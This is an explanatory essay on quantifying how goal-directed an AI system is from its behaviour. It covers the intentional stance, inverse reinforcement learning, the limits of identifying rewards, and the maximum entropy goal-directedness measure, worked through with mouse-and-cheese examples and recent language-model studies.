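# Measuring how goal-directed an AI system is from its behaviour

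## What it means to infer goals from behaviour

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Philosophers have long disagreed about when it is right to say that an animal or a machine has a goal. More recently, computer scientists have tried to quantify goal-directedness from a system's behaviour alone. They do this partly for safety, because many of the harms that people fear from AI involve a system that pursues goals, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Developers could use a score to tell how far a given system pursues goals.

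MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and walks left or right. Suppose it walks towards the cheese eight times in ten. We want to know whether it is pursuing the cheese and, if so, how strongly. A mouse that ignored the cheese would find it half the time, so eight in ten looks like more than luck, but a mouse intent only on getting the cheese would do better.

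A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it completely describes a system's behaviour. This mouse's policy is to go left with probability 0.8 if the cheese is on the left, and right with probability 0.8 if it is on the right. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. With +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always walks to the cheese has an expected utility of 1, and one that walks at random has 0.

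Most systems make many decisions in a row, and the standard model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities of moving to each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. In a longer corridor, the state would be the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and each action would move the mouse one square. A *reward function* is a utility function that assigns a value to each step, and the system is supposed to maximise the sum over time. The reward might be 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 on every other step. A policy is *optimal* for a utility or reward function if no other policy has a higher expected utility or expected total reward.

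The last tool is a way of scoring predictions. Before the mouse moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible action. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the mouse then takes. The best possible score is ln 1 = 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and every other score is negative. Suppose the mouse walks towards the cheese in eight of ten runs. A forecaster who gives "towards" a probability of 0.8 every time scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 on each of those eight runs and ln 0.2 = −1.61 on each of the other two, an average of −0.50. A forecaster who says fifty-fifty every time averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The first forecaster does better by 0.19 *nats* per run. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.

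Overconfidence lowers the average score sharply on this scale. A forecaster who said "towards, with probability 0.99" averages −0.93, worse than the one who claimed to know nothing. A forecaster gets the best average by stating the true frequency, so the hypothesis "it wants cheese" must include some allowance for mistakes before anyone can score it fairly.

### The intentional stance

In this literature, the idea that prediction is the test for having a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The opponent could trace the physical processes inside the machine (the physical stance), or study the program and work out what it will do if nothing breaks (the design stance). Neither is practical against a good chess program. It is easier to ask what the best move would be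 for a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. An opponent who does this is taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Dennett (1981) describes the procedure in *True Believers*. An observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett (1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing about its training.

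Dennett also claimed that if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires. In his view, having them means nothing more than being predictable in this way.

One objection is that predictability depends on who is predicting. Dennett considered the philosopher Robert Nozick's version, in which Martians understand physics so well that they can forecast every movement on Wall Street, particle by particle, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. The objection suggests that stockbrokers have goals only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and someone who sees only the particles doesn't see what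 those cases have in common. On this view, observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact about the system.

This makes measurement possible, because predictions can be more or less accurate. Dennett wrote in *Real Patterns* (1991) that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. In the units above, a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the remaining tenth beats blind guessing by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats a move, if the opponent always plays one of those moves. Dennett also thought that systems differ in how fully they have beliefs. A thermostat has something like a belief that the room is too cold, but only a minimal one, since the same device attached to other equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system gains senses and ways of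 acting, fewer such substitutions work. He saw no sharp boundary between thermostats and people. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, directly on the idea that predictive success is a matter of degree. It measures how much better than chance a goal predicts the behaviour.

### Why any behaviour fits some goal

The psychologist B. F. Skinner distrusted all talk of beliefs and desires because, in Dennett's summary, it is too easy to fit to the data. Dennett's own account of how people use the intentional stance gives this complaint some support. When a prediction about someone fails, we first revise our view of what they knew or wanted, and only later question whether they are rational. With enough such revisions, no behaviour could count against the theory.

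Dennett illustrates the danger with the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

The trick works on everything. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction, which he notes others had given before him. Take any policy that settles on one action after each history *h* (a history being everything that has happened so far). Define

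U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for each step on which the agent acts as that policy would, and 0 otherwise. Over *T* steps, the policy collects *T*, while another policy that departs from it on *k* steps collects *T* − *k*. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which is maximising expected utility for a suitable utility function.

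The other construction gives every outcome the same utility, *c*. Since the outcome probabilities sum to 1, every policy has expected utility *c*, so every policy is optimal.

Shah's construction only works for a policy that settles on one action, so it doesn't cover a mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8. One can extend it by assigning utility 1 to any action the mouse ever takes, but then both directions get 1 and the utility function is constant. No utility function over what happens in the corridor makes an 80/20 split the only optimal policy. Expected utility is an average, so if mixing two actions is optimal, each of them is also optimal by itself. A measure that allows for imperfect pursuit of a goal therefore needs a model of how a system with a goal makes mistakes.

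The table shows that optimality means little without further conditions. It covers the four deterministic policies, and its fifth column uses Shah's construction, rewritten for each policy.

| Policy | Chance of cheese | Optimal if cheese is good? | Optimal if cheese is bad? | Optimal for a utility that pays for its own actions? | Optimal for a constant utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
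| Always away from it | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always left | ½ | no | no | yes | yes |
| Always right | ½ | no | no | yes | yes |

### Four remedies

One can restrict what the utility function may depend on, penalise complicated utility functions, compare the goal with another explanation of the behaviour, or change the environment and observe how the system responds.

Restriction is the simplest of these. If the utility may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the column that rewards actions drops out of the table. The mouse that always turns left is then optimal only for a utility that assigns the same value to getting the cheese and not getting it, which seems right. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as an outcome. If the mouse turns left because it likes the warmth at that end of the corridor, the restricted measure will wrongly class it as aimless.

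Penalising complexity avoids that decision. In a corridor with 1,000 distinguishable situations and two actions in each, listing an arbitrary policy takes 1,000 bits. Specifying a utility function that rewards exactly those actions takes just as many, while "cheese is good" takes the same few words however many situations there are. Dennett made a similar point about pictures. A frame of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot, and it contains a pattern only if some description is shorter. Giving each frame a name doesn't help, because a scheme that names every possible frame needs names 900 bits long.

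Simplicity alone can't identify a system's goal, because a constant utility function, which any behaviour maximises, is about as simple as a utility function can be. We also have to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and Dennett doubted that there was one correct way to trade them off. He imagined two people betting on the next dot in a series, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few, and both may get rich. Similarly, two goals could fit the same system, one more simply and the other more accurately.

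Comparing a goal-based explanation with chance rules out the constant utility, because a forecaster who knows only that the mouse is indifferent can do no better than fifty-fifty. But chance is too weak a baseline to rule out a utility that rewards the mouse's own actions. Such a utility predicts every move of the always-left mouse, beating chance by the full 0.69 nats. Excluding it requires a stronger baseline, such as the rule "turn left", which predicts just as well without mentioning a goal. Dennett disqualifies the lectern for much the same reason, since we already knew that it would do nothing, and the story about its desires added no predictive power.

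The remaining remedy is experimental. Dennett described a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. Suppose the bar is moved an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but we would expect it to take a fifth step. "It wants the food" predicts that fifth step and could be proved wrong, whereas a utility function copied from the mouse's earlier movements makes no prediction about the new situation.

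Shah's construction assumes access to the entire policy, including what the mouse would do with the bar in every possible place, and a utility function that encodes all of that will fit the result of any experiment. The remedy works because real observers never have the entire policy. The system must also be able to perceive the change. Dennett's example is a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two displays. If he is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, he will press the button under the line that *seems* longer. His goal hasn't changed, but an observer who looked only at the real lengths would think that it had.

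### What goal-directedness is not

Goal-directedness is easy to confuse with capability. Two mice might both reach the cheese in this corridor eight times in ten. One has a poor nose, which gives the right direction 80% of the time, and always follows it. The other has a perfect nose but heads for the cheese on only 60% of runs. On the rest it wanders at random and finds the cheese half the time, so its success rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Their records are identical, but only the first does everything it can to get the cheese. It would take a separate test of their noses to tell them apart.

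According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices violate the rules of expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Some people concluded that very capable AI systems will look like utility maximisers, and hence that they will pursue goals in the dangerous sense. Shah accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second. The always-left mouse and the twitching creature are perfectly consistent, and if consistency rules out no behaviour, it can't distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. This objection doesn't address a separate argument, which Shah leaves for another essay, that people are likely to build goal-directed systems anyway.

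How goal-directed a system is and which goal it has are separate questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the practice of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, addresses the second. MacDermott and colleagues address the first by asking to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal at all. A method that always returns the best-fitting reward function will return one even for a mouse that wanders at random. Conversely, to take their example, someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but have no clear idea in which direction.

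## How well a reward function can explain behaviour

Researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning to find out which goal a system has. Its methods have to rate how well each candidate reward function fits the system's behaviour, so the best candidate's rating is an obvious starting point for measuring goal-directedness.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the basic version, the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, assumes the policy is optimal, and looks for reward functions that would make it optimal. The test for optimality uses the *value* of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If rewards depend only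 on the state, a policy is optimal exactly when no action, in any state, leads on average to states of higher value than the action the policy chooses.

A mouse lives in a house with two rooms, A and B. On each step it can stay put or cross over, and it always crosses from A to B and stays in B. The rewards per step in A and B are *R*_A and *R*_B. Under this policy, being in B is worth *R*_B/(1 − γ), and being in A is worth *R*_A + γ*R*_B/(1 − γ). The difference is *R*_B − *R*_A, so the policy is optimal whenever *R*_B is at least as large as *R*_A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this condition, as do 0 and 100, −5 and −4, and 7 and 7.

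Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They chose among the remaining reward functions with a rule of thumb, which maximises the margin by which the observed policy beats the alternatives, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. If rewards in the two-room house must lie between 0 and 1, the rule maximises 2(*R*_B − *R*_A) − λ(*R*_A + *R*_B), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any λ below 2, the result is *R*_A = 0 and *R*_B = 1. Above 2, both rewards are zero, so the rule assigns the mouse no goal even though its behaviour is the same.

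### Allowing for mistakes

One wrong turn makes a policy suboptimal, so this version can't handle the mouse that finds the cheese eight times in ten. *Maximum causal entropy* IRL, which Brian Ziebart developed and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive step by step, assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

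where the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available in state *s*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The *rationality parameter* β sets how sharply the agent favours better actions: 0 means random choice, and infinity means always the best. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the probability of walking towards it is e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The last column of the table gives the average log score of that prediction for the mouse that succeeds eight times in ten.

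| β | Predicted chance of walking towards the cheese | Average log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 |
| infinity | 1 | minus infinity |

Only the product of β and the reward affects the prediction, so Ziebart's method fixes β at 1 and varies the size of the reward instead. The observer lists *features* that the agent might care about, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights start at zero. In each round, the observer works out the policy predicted from the current weights, compares how often the predicted and real agents obtain each feature, and raises the weight of any feature that the real agent obtains more often. With the single feature "got the cheese", a weight of 0 gives a predicted success rate of 0.5, while the real rate is 0.8. Adding the difference gives a weight of 0.3 and a prediction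 of 0.57. The next round gives a weight of 0.53 and a prediction of 0.63. The weight settles at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the prediction is 0.8.

Gleave and Toyer show that this procedure can be justified in two ways. It finds the most random policy that matches the agent's average features, and so assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. It also finds the weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable.

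With several decisions in a row, the observer computes *Q* backwards from the last step. The value of a state is ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*), a softened maximum, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. As a side effect, the softened maximum adds value to states where the agent can randomise between actions. A state with two actions that each give a reward of 0 has the value ln 2 = 0.69, while a state with one action that gives a reward of 0.5 has the value 0.5. An agent choosing between these states would enter the one with the higher reward only 45% of the time. The closely related *Boltzmann* model, which assumes perfect play after the current step, gives 62% for β = 1.

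### From fit to score

Suppose the observer has ten runs, eight of them successful. The best-fitting reward predicts success with probability 0.8, so it beats a fifty-fifty forecast by the familiar 0.19 nats a run, or 1.93 nats in all. Without that baseline the total log score, −5.00, would mean little, since every extra run adds another negative term however keen the mouse is. (An observer who tests a fixed reward, without fitting its size, must let β vary, or doubling the reward would change the score.)

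A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin can also have a positive gain. If it finds the cheese on six runs out of ten, the best-fitting reward predicts success with probability 0.6, and the gain is 0.20 nats. The best-fitting reward can never do worse than chance on the data used to fit it, because a reward of zero reproduces chance exactly.

The problem gets worse as the class of rewards gets larger. Suppose the reward can assign a separate value to each action in each situation in the corridor with 1,000 distinguishable situations, and the coin-tossing mouse passes through each situation once. Some reward in this class predicts all 1,000 moves with near certainty, for a gain of about 693 nats, the maximum for any behaviour. The observer can detect this mistake with *held-out data*, which are set aside before fitting. If the mouse passes through the same situations again, and the fitted reward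 gives a probability of 0.9 to its repeating each earlier move, the prediction is right half the time. Its average log probability per move is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2 = −1.20, much worse than the −0.69 for a fifty-fifty prediction.

Testing on held-out data doesn't catch the always-left mouse, because its new runs look just like its old ones, so the observer still has to limit the class of rewards. Writing rewards as code can make that limit visible. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as programs and improves them by evolutionary search until they explain an expert's behaviour. A person can then read the resulting program and check whether it refers to an outcome or only lists moves.

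### Finding the goal of an optimal agent

Even when a reward function explains behaviour well, other reward functions may explain it equally well. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the ambiguities that experiments can remove from those they can't. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units and rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The exception is a reward that is the same in every state, which no experiment can rule out.

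Other ambiguities come from watching the agent in only one environment. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that lies on the way. The experimenter can then move the walls so that *x* is eleven steps away and *y* is four. If the agent goes to *y*, it values *y*, and the distances show roughly how much.

An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will can recover the whole reward. The first experiments offer the agent choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the states it values most and least. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it gambles at α = 0.5, it values the state at most half-way between the worst and the best,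 and the next experiment tries α = 0.75. Each of these experiments halves the range of possible values for every remaining state at once, so the total number of experiments grows only as log(*d*/ε) for *d* states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about twenty experiments are enough.

The agent must understand every new environment, act optimally in it and keep the same reward throughout, which are strong assumptions. Amin and Singh consider complete control of the environment unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. They estimated the rewards from each of 100 random mazes separately, with various penalties on large rewards, and even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on some square. Using a series of mazes, each designed to eliminate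 as many candidate rewards as possible, was effective.

### Finding the goal of an agent that may be irrational

No choice of environments helps if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the same policy.

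The simplest case is also the most troublesome. Let *R* be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One mouse has the reward *R* and a planner that maximises it perfectly. Another has the reward −*R*, which penalises getting the cheese, and a planner that minimises reward perfectly, so it gets the cheese too.

| Action | *R* | −*R* |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | +1 | −1 |
| Away from it | −1 | +1 |

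The maximiser picks the higher number in the *R* column and the minimiser picks the lower number in the −*R* column, so both walk towards the cheese. They will agree in every other environment too, because the policies that maximise the expected total of *R* are exactly those that minimise the expected total of −*R*.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perfect minimiser, however contrived it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *description length*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Adding two minus signs to a program for the maximiser of *R* gives a program for the minimiser of −*R*, so the lengths differ by only a few bits, far too few to decide between the two explanations.

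Some degenerate pairs also have close to the lowest possible description length. A pair that fits a policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy. One pair that is almost as simple as the policy combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Another combines the reward from Shah's construction with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward on the next step. Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy contains a 200-bit reward and a 100-bit planner. The zero-reward pair then needs only slightly more than 300 bits, because it uses that whole program as its planner.

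For a perfect maximiser, the true pair may be about as short as these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for people it is longer, because an accurate description of a person's biases would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support by noting that people disagree, across cultures and even with themselves, about which choices are rational. If it is true, a preference for simplicity favours a wrong pair over the true one. Their whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived language could make any chosen pair short.

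Yet people do judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as roughly rational that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. IRL includes one such assumption, that β is never negative. With cheese worth −1, β = −0.69 would give the same probabilities as β = 0.69 does with cheese worth +1.

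### Being wrong about the agent

An observer's assumption about the planner may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Under one standard, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and under the other, it must rank all policies in the same order. Their proofs assume unlimited data.

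| What the observer assumes | Errors that still leave the right optimal policies | Errors that still leave the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | none | no guarantee even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann model | any, if the agent's most likely actions are always the best ones | a wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness only |

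The Boltzmann model can account for a lot of error, provided that the agent's mistakes never become more common than its best actions. Systematic biases, such as consistently overvaluing whatever is closest, break that condition.

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how actions change the state. Suppose a mouse can eat a small piece of cheese, worth 1, at once or a large piece, worth 3, after two steps. Its discount factor γ is 0.5, so the large piece is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 to it now. With β = 1, it takes the small piece 56% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers from the 56% that the large piece has a reward of 0.75/0.9² = 0.93. The observer would then wrongly expect the mouse to prefer the small piece when both are equally close.

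Skalse and Abate point out that their analysis requires exact agreement, and that a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably give a slightly wrong reward. Restricting rewards to a narrow class can also help. For example, if only one transition ever gives any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

### Measuring the degree without knowing the goal

We may be able to measure how goal-directed an agent is without identifying its goal, because the score is the fit of the best reward, and all the rewards that tie for best fit equally well. The maximiser of *R* and the minimiser of −*R* both predict every step towards the cheese with certainty and gain 0.69 nats a run. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post whose author co-wrote the Occam's razor paper, makes a similar distinction. If two theories always make the same predictions, people can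 use either for prediction and need to choose between them only if they want to know the preferences themselves.

The planner that ignores its reward is a bigger problem for the measurement, because it predicts the behaviour as well as the others do but has no goal. The same steps towards the cheese could therefore come from a mouse with the highest possible goal-directedness or from one with none, and predictive success alone can't distinguish them.

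The score also depends on what kind of mistakes the observer assumes the agent makes. Suppose a mouse's sense of smell swaps left and right whenever the cheese is far away, which happens on half the runs. The mouse always goes where it thinks the cheese is, so it finds the cheese half the time. If the observer assumes that mistakes are random, a reward for cheese predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, and the mouse scores zero even though it always pursues the cheese. An observer who knew about the swap would predict every move and give the mouse the maximum score of 0.69.

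MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, on their measure, a policy that does as badly as possible at some goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible. This also limits the measure's use for safety, because a developer would want to know which of the two a system is.

Ties between rewards therefore seem harmless to the measurement, but the assumptions about planners can distort it. A score is meaningful only together with the class of rewards and the model of mistakes used to compute it. Given those, a high score on held-out data shows that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour better than chance, but not that the best explanation involves a goal.

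### Language models

Most applications of IRL to language models have started from a known training goal and tried to recover it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model standing in for human raters. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they tried to reconstruct that reward from the models' outputs.

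For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the original model. They then fitted a reward function to score the non-toxic output higher, using a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of the text. The fitting procedure penalised a wrongly ordered pair twice as much as it credited a correctly ordered pair with the same margin. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original classifier.

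A simpler trial used 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half of them toxic. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40, so it separated toxic from non-toxic sentences much better than it ranked them.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the models' goals than they look. The researchers used toxicity to choose which outputs to pair, so the data used for fitting already contained much of the answer. When they left out the toxic examples, precision in the simple trial fell to 0.64. Someone who didn't already suspect that toxicity was the goal wouldn't know how to sort the outputs. The method also doesn't compare the probability of the model's own choices with a baseline, so it doesn't measure how goal-directed the model is.

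*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) replaces the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards, which shows when several goals remain plausible. It tracks how the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, then fine-tunes a model on the inferred reward to test whether that reward is useful for training. As recently as 2022, Gleave and Toyer reported that such Bayesian methods worked only in small, simple environments. A narrow distribution is also reassuring only if the assumed planner is right, since no amount of evidence separates a maximiser of *R* from a minimiser of −*R*. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a partial check that uses psychologists' models of how people infer goals to test whether a learned reward still holds under different assumptions.

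In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that language-model agents meet the conditions needed to identify a goal through experiments, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. It chose the best move less often in harder mazes, which were larger and more cluttered.

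In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal on every run. In others the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. An observer using IRL that assumes mistakes are random would probably conclude that the model values keys. But its moves in these mazes are also consistent with wanting only the goal square and misjudging when a key is needed.

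## How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) generalises the comparison with a fifty-fifty forecast. MacDermott and colleagues start from a utility function and predict how a system would behave if it pursued that utility with a given level of competence. The score is how much better this prediction matches the system's actual behaviour than a uniform guess does, using the level of competence that fits best. Unlike maximum causal entropy IRL, MEG can also score a utility function the observer picked in advance.

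The calculation begins with the *attainable* utilities, meaning every expected utility that some policy could achieve. In the corridor, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, they run from −1 to 1. For each attainable utility, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it. From all these policies the observer takes the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

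MEG(π) = max E[Σ (ln π′(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))].

Here π is the system's policy, and the maximum is over the most random policies π′. The sum runs over the system's decisions, *a* is the action it takes in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of actions available. The expectation is over what the system actually does.

The mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.6. So does a lopsided mouse that always finds cheese on the right but finds it on the left only six times in ten. The measure of randomness is *entropy*, the average of minus the log probability of the action taken, which is 0.50 for the first mouse and 0.34 for the lopsided one. No policy with an expected utility of 0.6 is more random than the first mouse's. It is the Boltzmann policy with β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whose average log score of −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform guess, gives the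 mouse a MEG of 0.19 nats. A mouse that never misses the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. (MacDermott and colleagues label the best-fitting policy 0.8, after its success rate, although their definition labels policies by expected utility.)

Gleave and Toyer note that predicting with the most random policy that fits the known facts minimises a forecaster's expected loss if an adversary can pick the real policy from all those that fit. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. Predicting success with probability 0.8 on both sides scores −0.50 on average for every mouse with that expected utility, including the even and lopsided ones. A forecaster who predicted with the lopsided mouse's policy instead would score minus infinity if the real mouse ever missed cheese on the right.

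This guarantee has a less welcome side. In the Boltzmann model, the log probability of an action is β times its utility, minus a term that is the same for every action. Averaging over the mouse's behaviour and subtracting the uniform guess shows that its MEG is the largest value, over all β, of

0.6β − ln((e^β + e^−β)/2).

At β = 0.69 this comes to 0.416 − 0.223 = 0.193. The mouse's behaviour enters the formula only through the 0.6. So for a known utility function, MEG depends only on expected utility, and it gives the lopsided mouse and the even one the same score, although the lopsided mouse is more predictable. MEG puts expected utility on a scale that reflects how easily a random policy could have done as well.

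### Scale, bounds and influence

Doubling every utility or adding a constant shouldn't change the score, but doubling does change it if β is fixed at 1. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, doubling the utilities moves the average log score from −0.13 to −0.018. Those figures fit a mouse that always gets the cheese. For the mouse that succeeds eight times in ten, doubling makes the score worse. MEG avoids the problem because doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the predictions stay the same. Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the score either.

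MEG is never negative. An online critic pointed out that the first published proof of this was wrong, because an average log score has no lower limit. MacDermott conceded that the proof didn't work but thought the result was still true, and supplied a new proof. The uniform policy is always one of the most random policies for the utility it achieves, so the forecaster can always choose it and score zero.

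The upper limit of MEG is the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each one. A system reaches this limit when there is only one optimal policy and the system follows it. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, so longer tasks allow higher scores, which makes raw totals hard to compare. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time over a series of ten corridors has a MEG of 1.93 nats, while a mouse that makes one decision and gets it right has only 0.69. As a share of the maximum, the first scores 28% and the second 100%.

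The remaining property is that MEG is zero when a system's decisions can't affect anything in the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG in a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, its probabilities given its direct causes. In the corridor, the cheese's location affects the mouse's movement, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. If no chain of arrows leads from the system's decisions to anything in the utility function, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is the uniform one, so the forecaster can do no better than chance. For example, a mouse that turns left before every thunderstorm scores zero for any utility function that depends only on the weather, however reliable the correlation.

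### Computing the score

In an MDP, the most random policies all have the "soft" form used in maximum causal entropy IRL and differ only in β, so the observer only has to find β. The algorithm adjusts β much as Ziebart's method adjusts its weights. In each round, it computes the soft policy backwards from the last step and compares the policy's expected utility with the real system's. It then raises β if the policy's utility is too low, or lowers β if it is too high, in proportion to the difference.

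Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search can't get stuck on a value that is only locally best. If the system is optimal, the best β may be infinite, in which case the algorithm approaches the right score but never reaches it.

A mouse making two moves in a corridor illustrates the backward calculation. The cheese is two squares to the mouse's right, and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that moves at random reaches the cheese a quarter of the time, while the mouse in this example reaches it half the time. The best β is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

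- On the last move, a mouse next to the cheese has weights of e^β = 3 for right and 1 for left, so the soft policy goes right with probability 3/4.
- A mouse that went left first can no longer reach the cheese. Both actions have a weight of 1, and the soft policy is fifty-fifty.
- On the first move, the weight of each action is the sum of the weights in the square it leads to. That gives 4 for right and 2 for left, so the soft policy goes right with probability 2/3.

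The predicted success rate is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which matches the mouse's actual rate. The mouse's MEG is 0.14 nats out of a possible 1.39, while a mouse that succeeds half the time in the one-step corridor has a MEG of zero. A mouse that always goes right first and then picks its second move by a fair coin toss also gets 0.14, because it has the same success rate.

When the observer has only a sample of runs, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over those runs, which they describe as an unbiased estimate. The estimate is unbiased for a fixed β, but when the observer fits β to ten runs of a coin-tossing mouse, it averages about 0.05 nats instead of zero. This bias matters for language-model agents because their action probabilities can be hard to read directly. Arghal and colleagues observed that once their model had reasoned about a move, it gave a probability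 close to 1 to the move it then output, so they had to estimate its policy by counting its actions over ten runs in each of their standard mazes.

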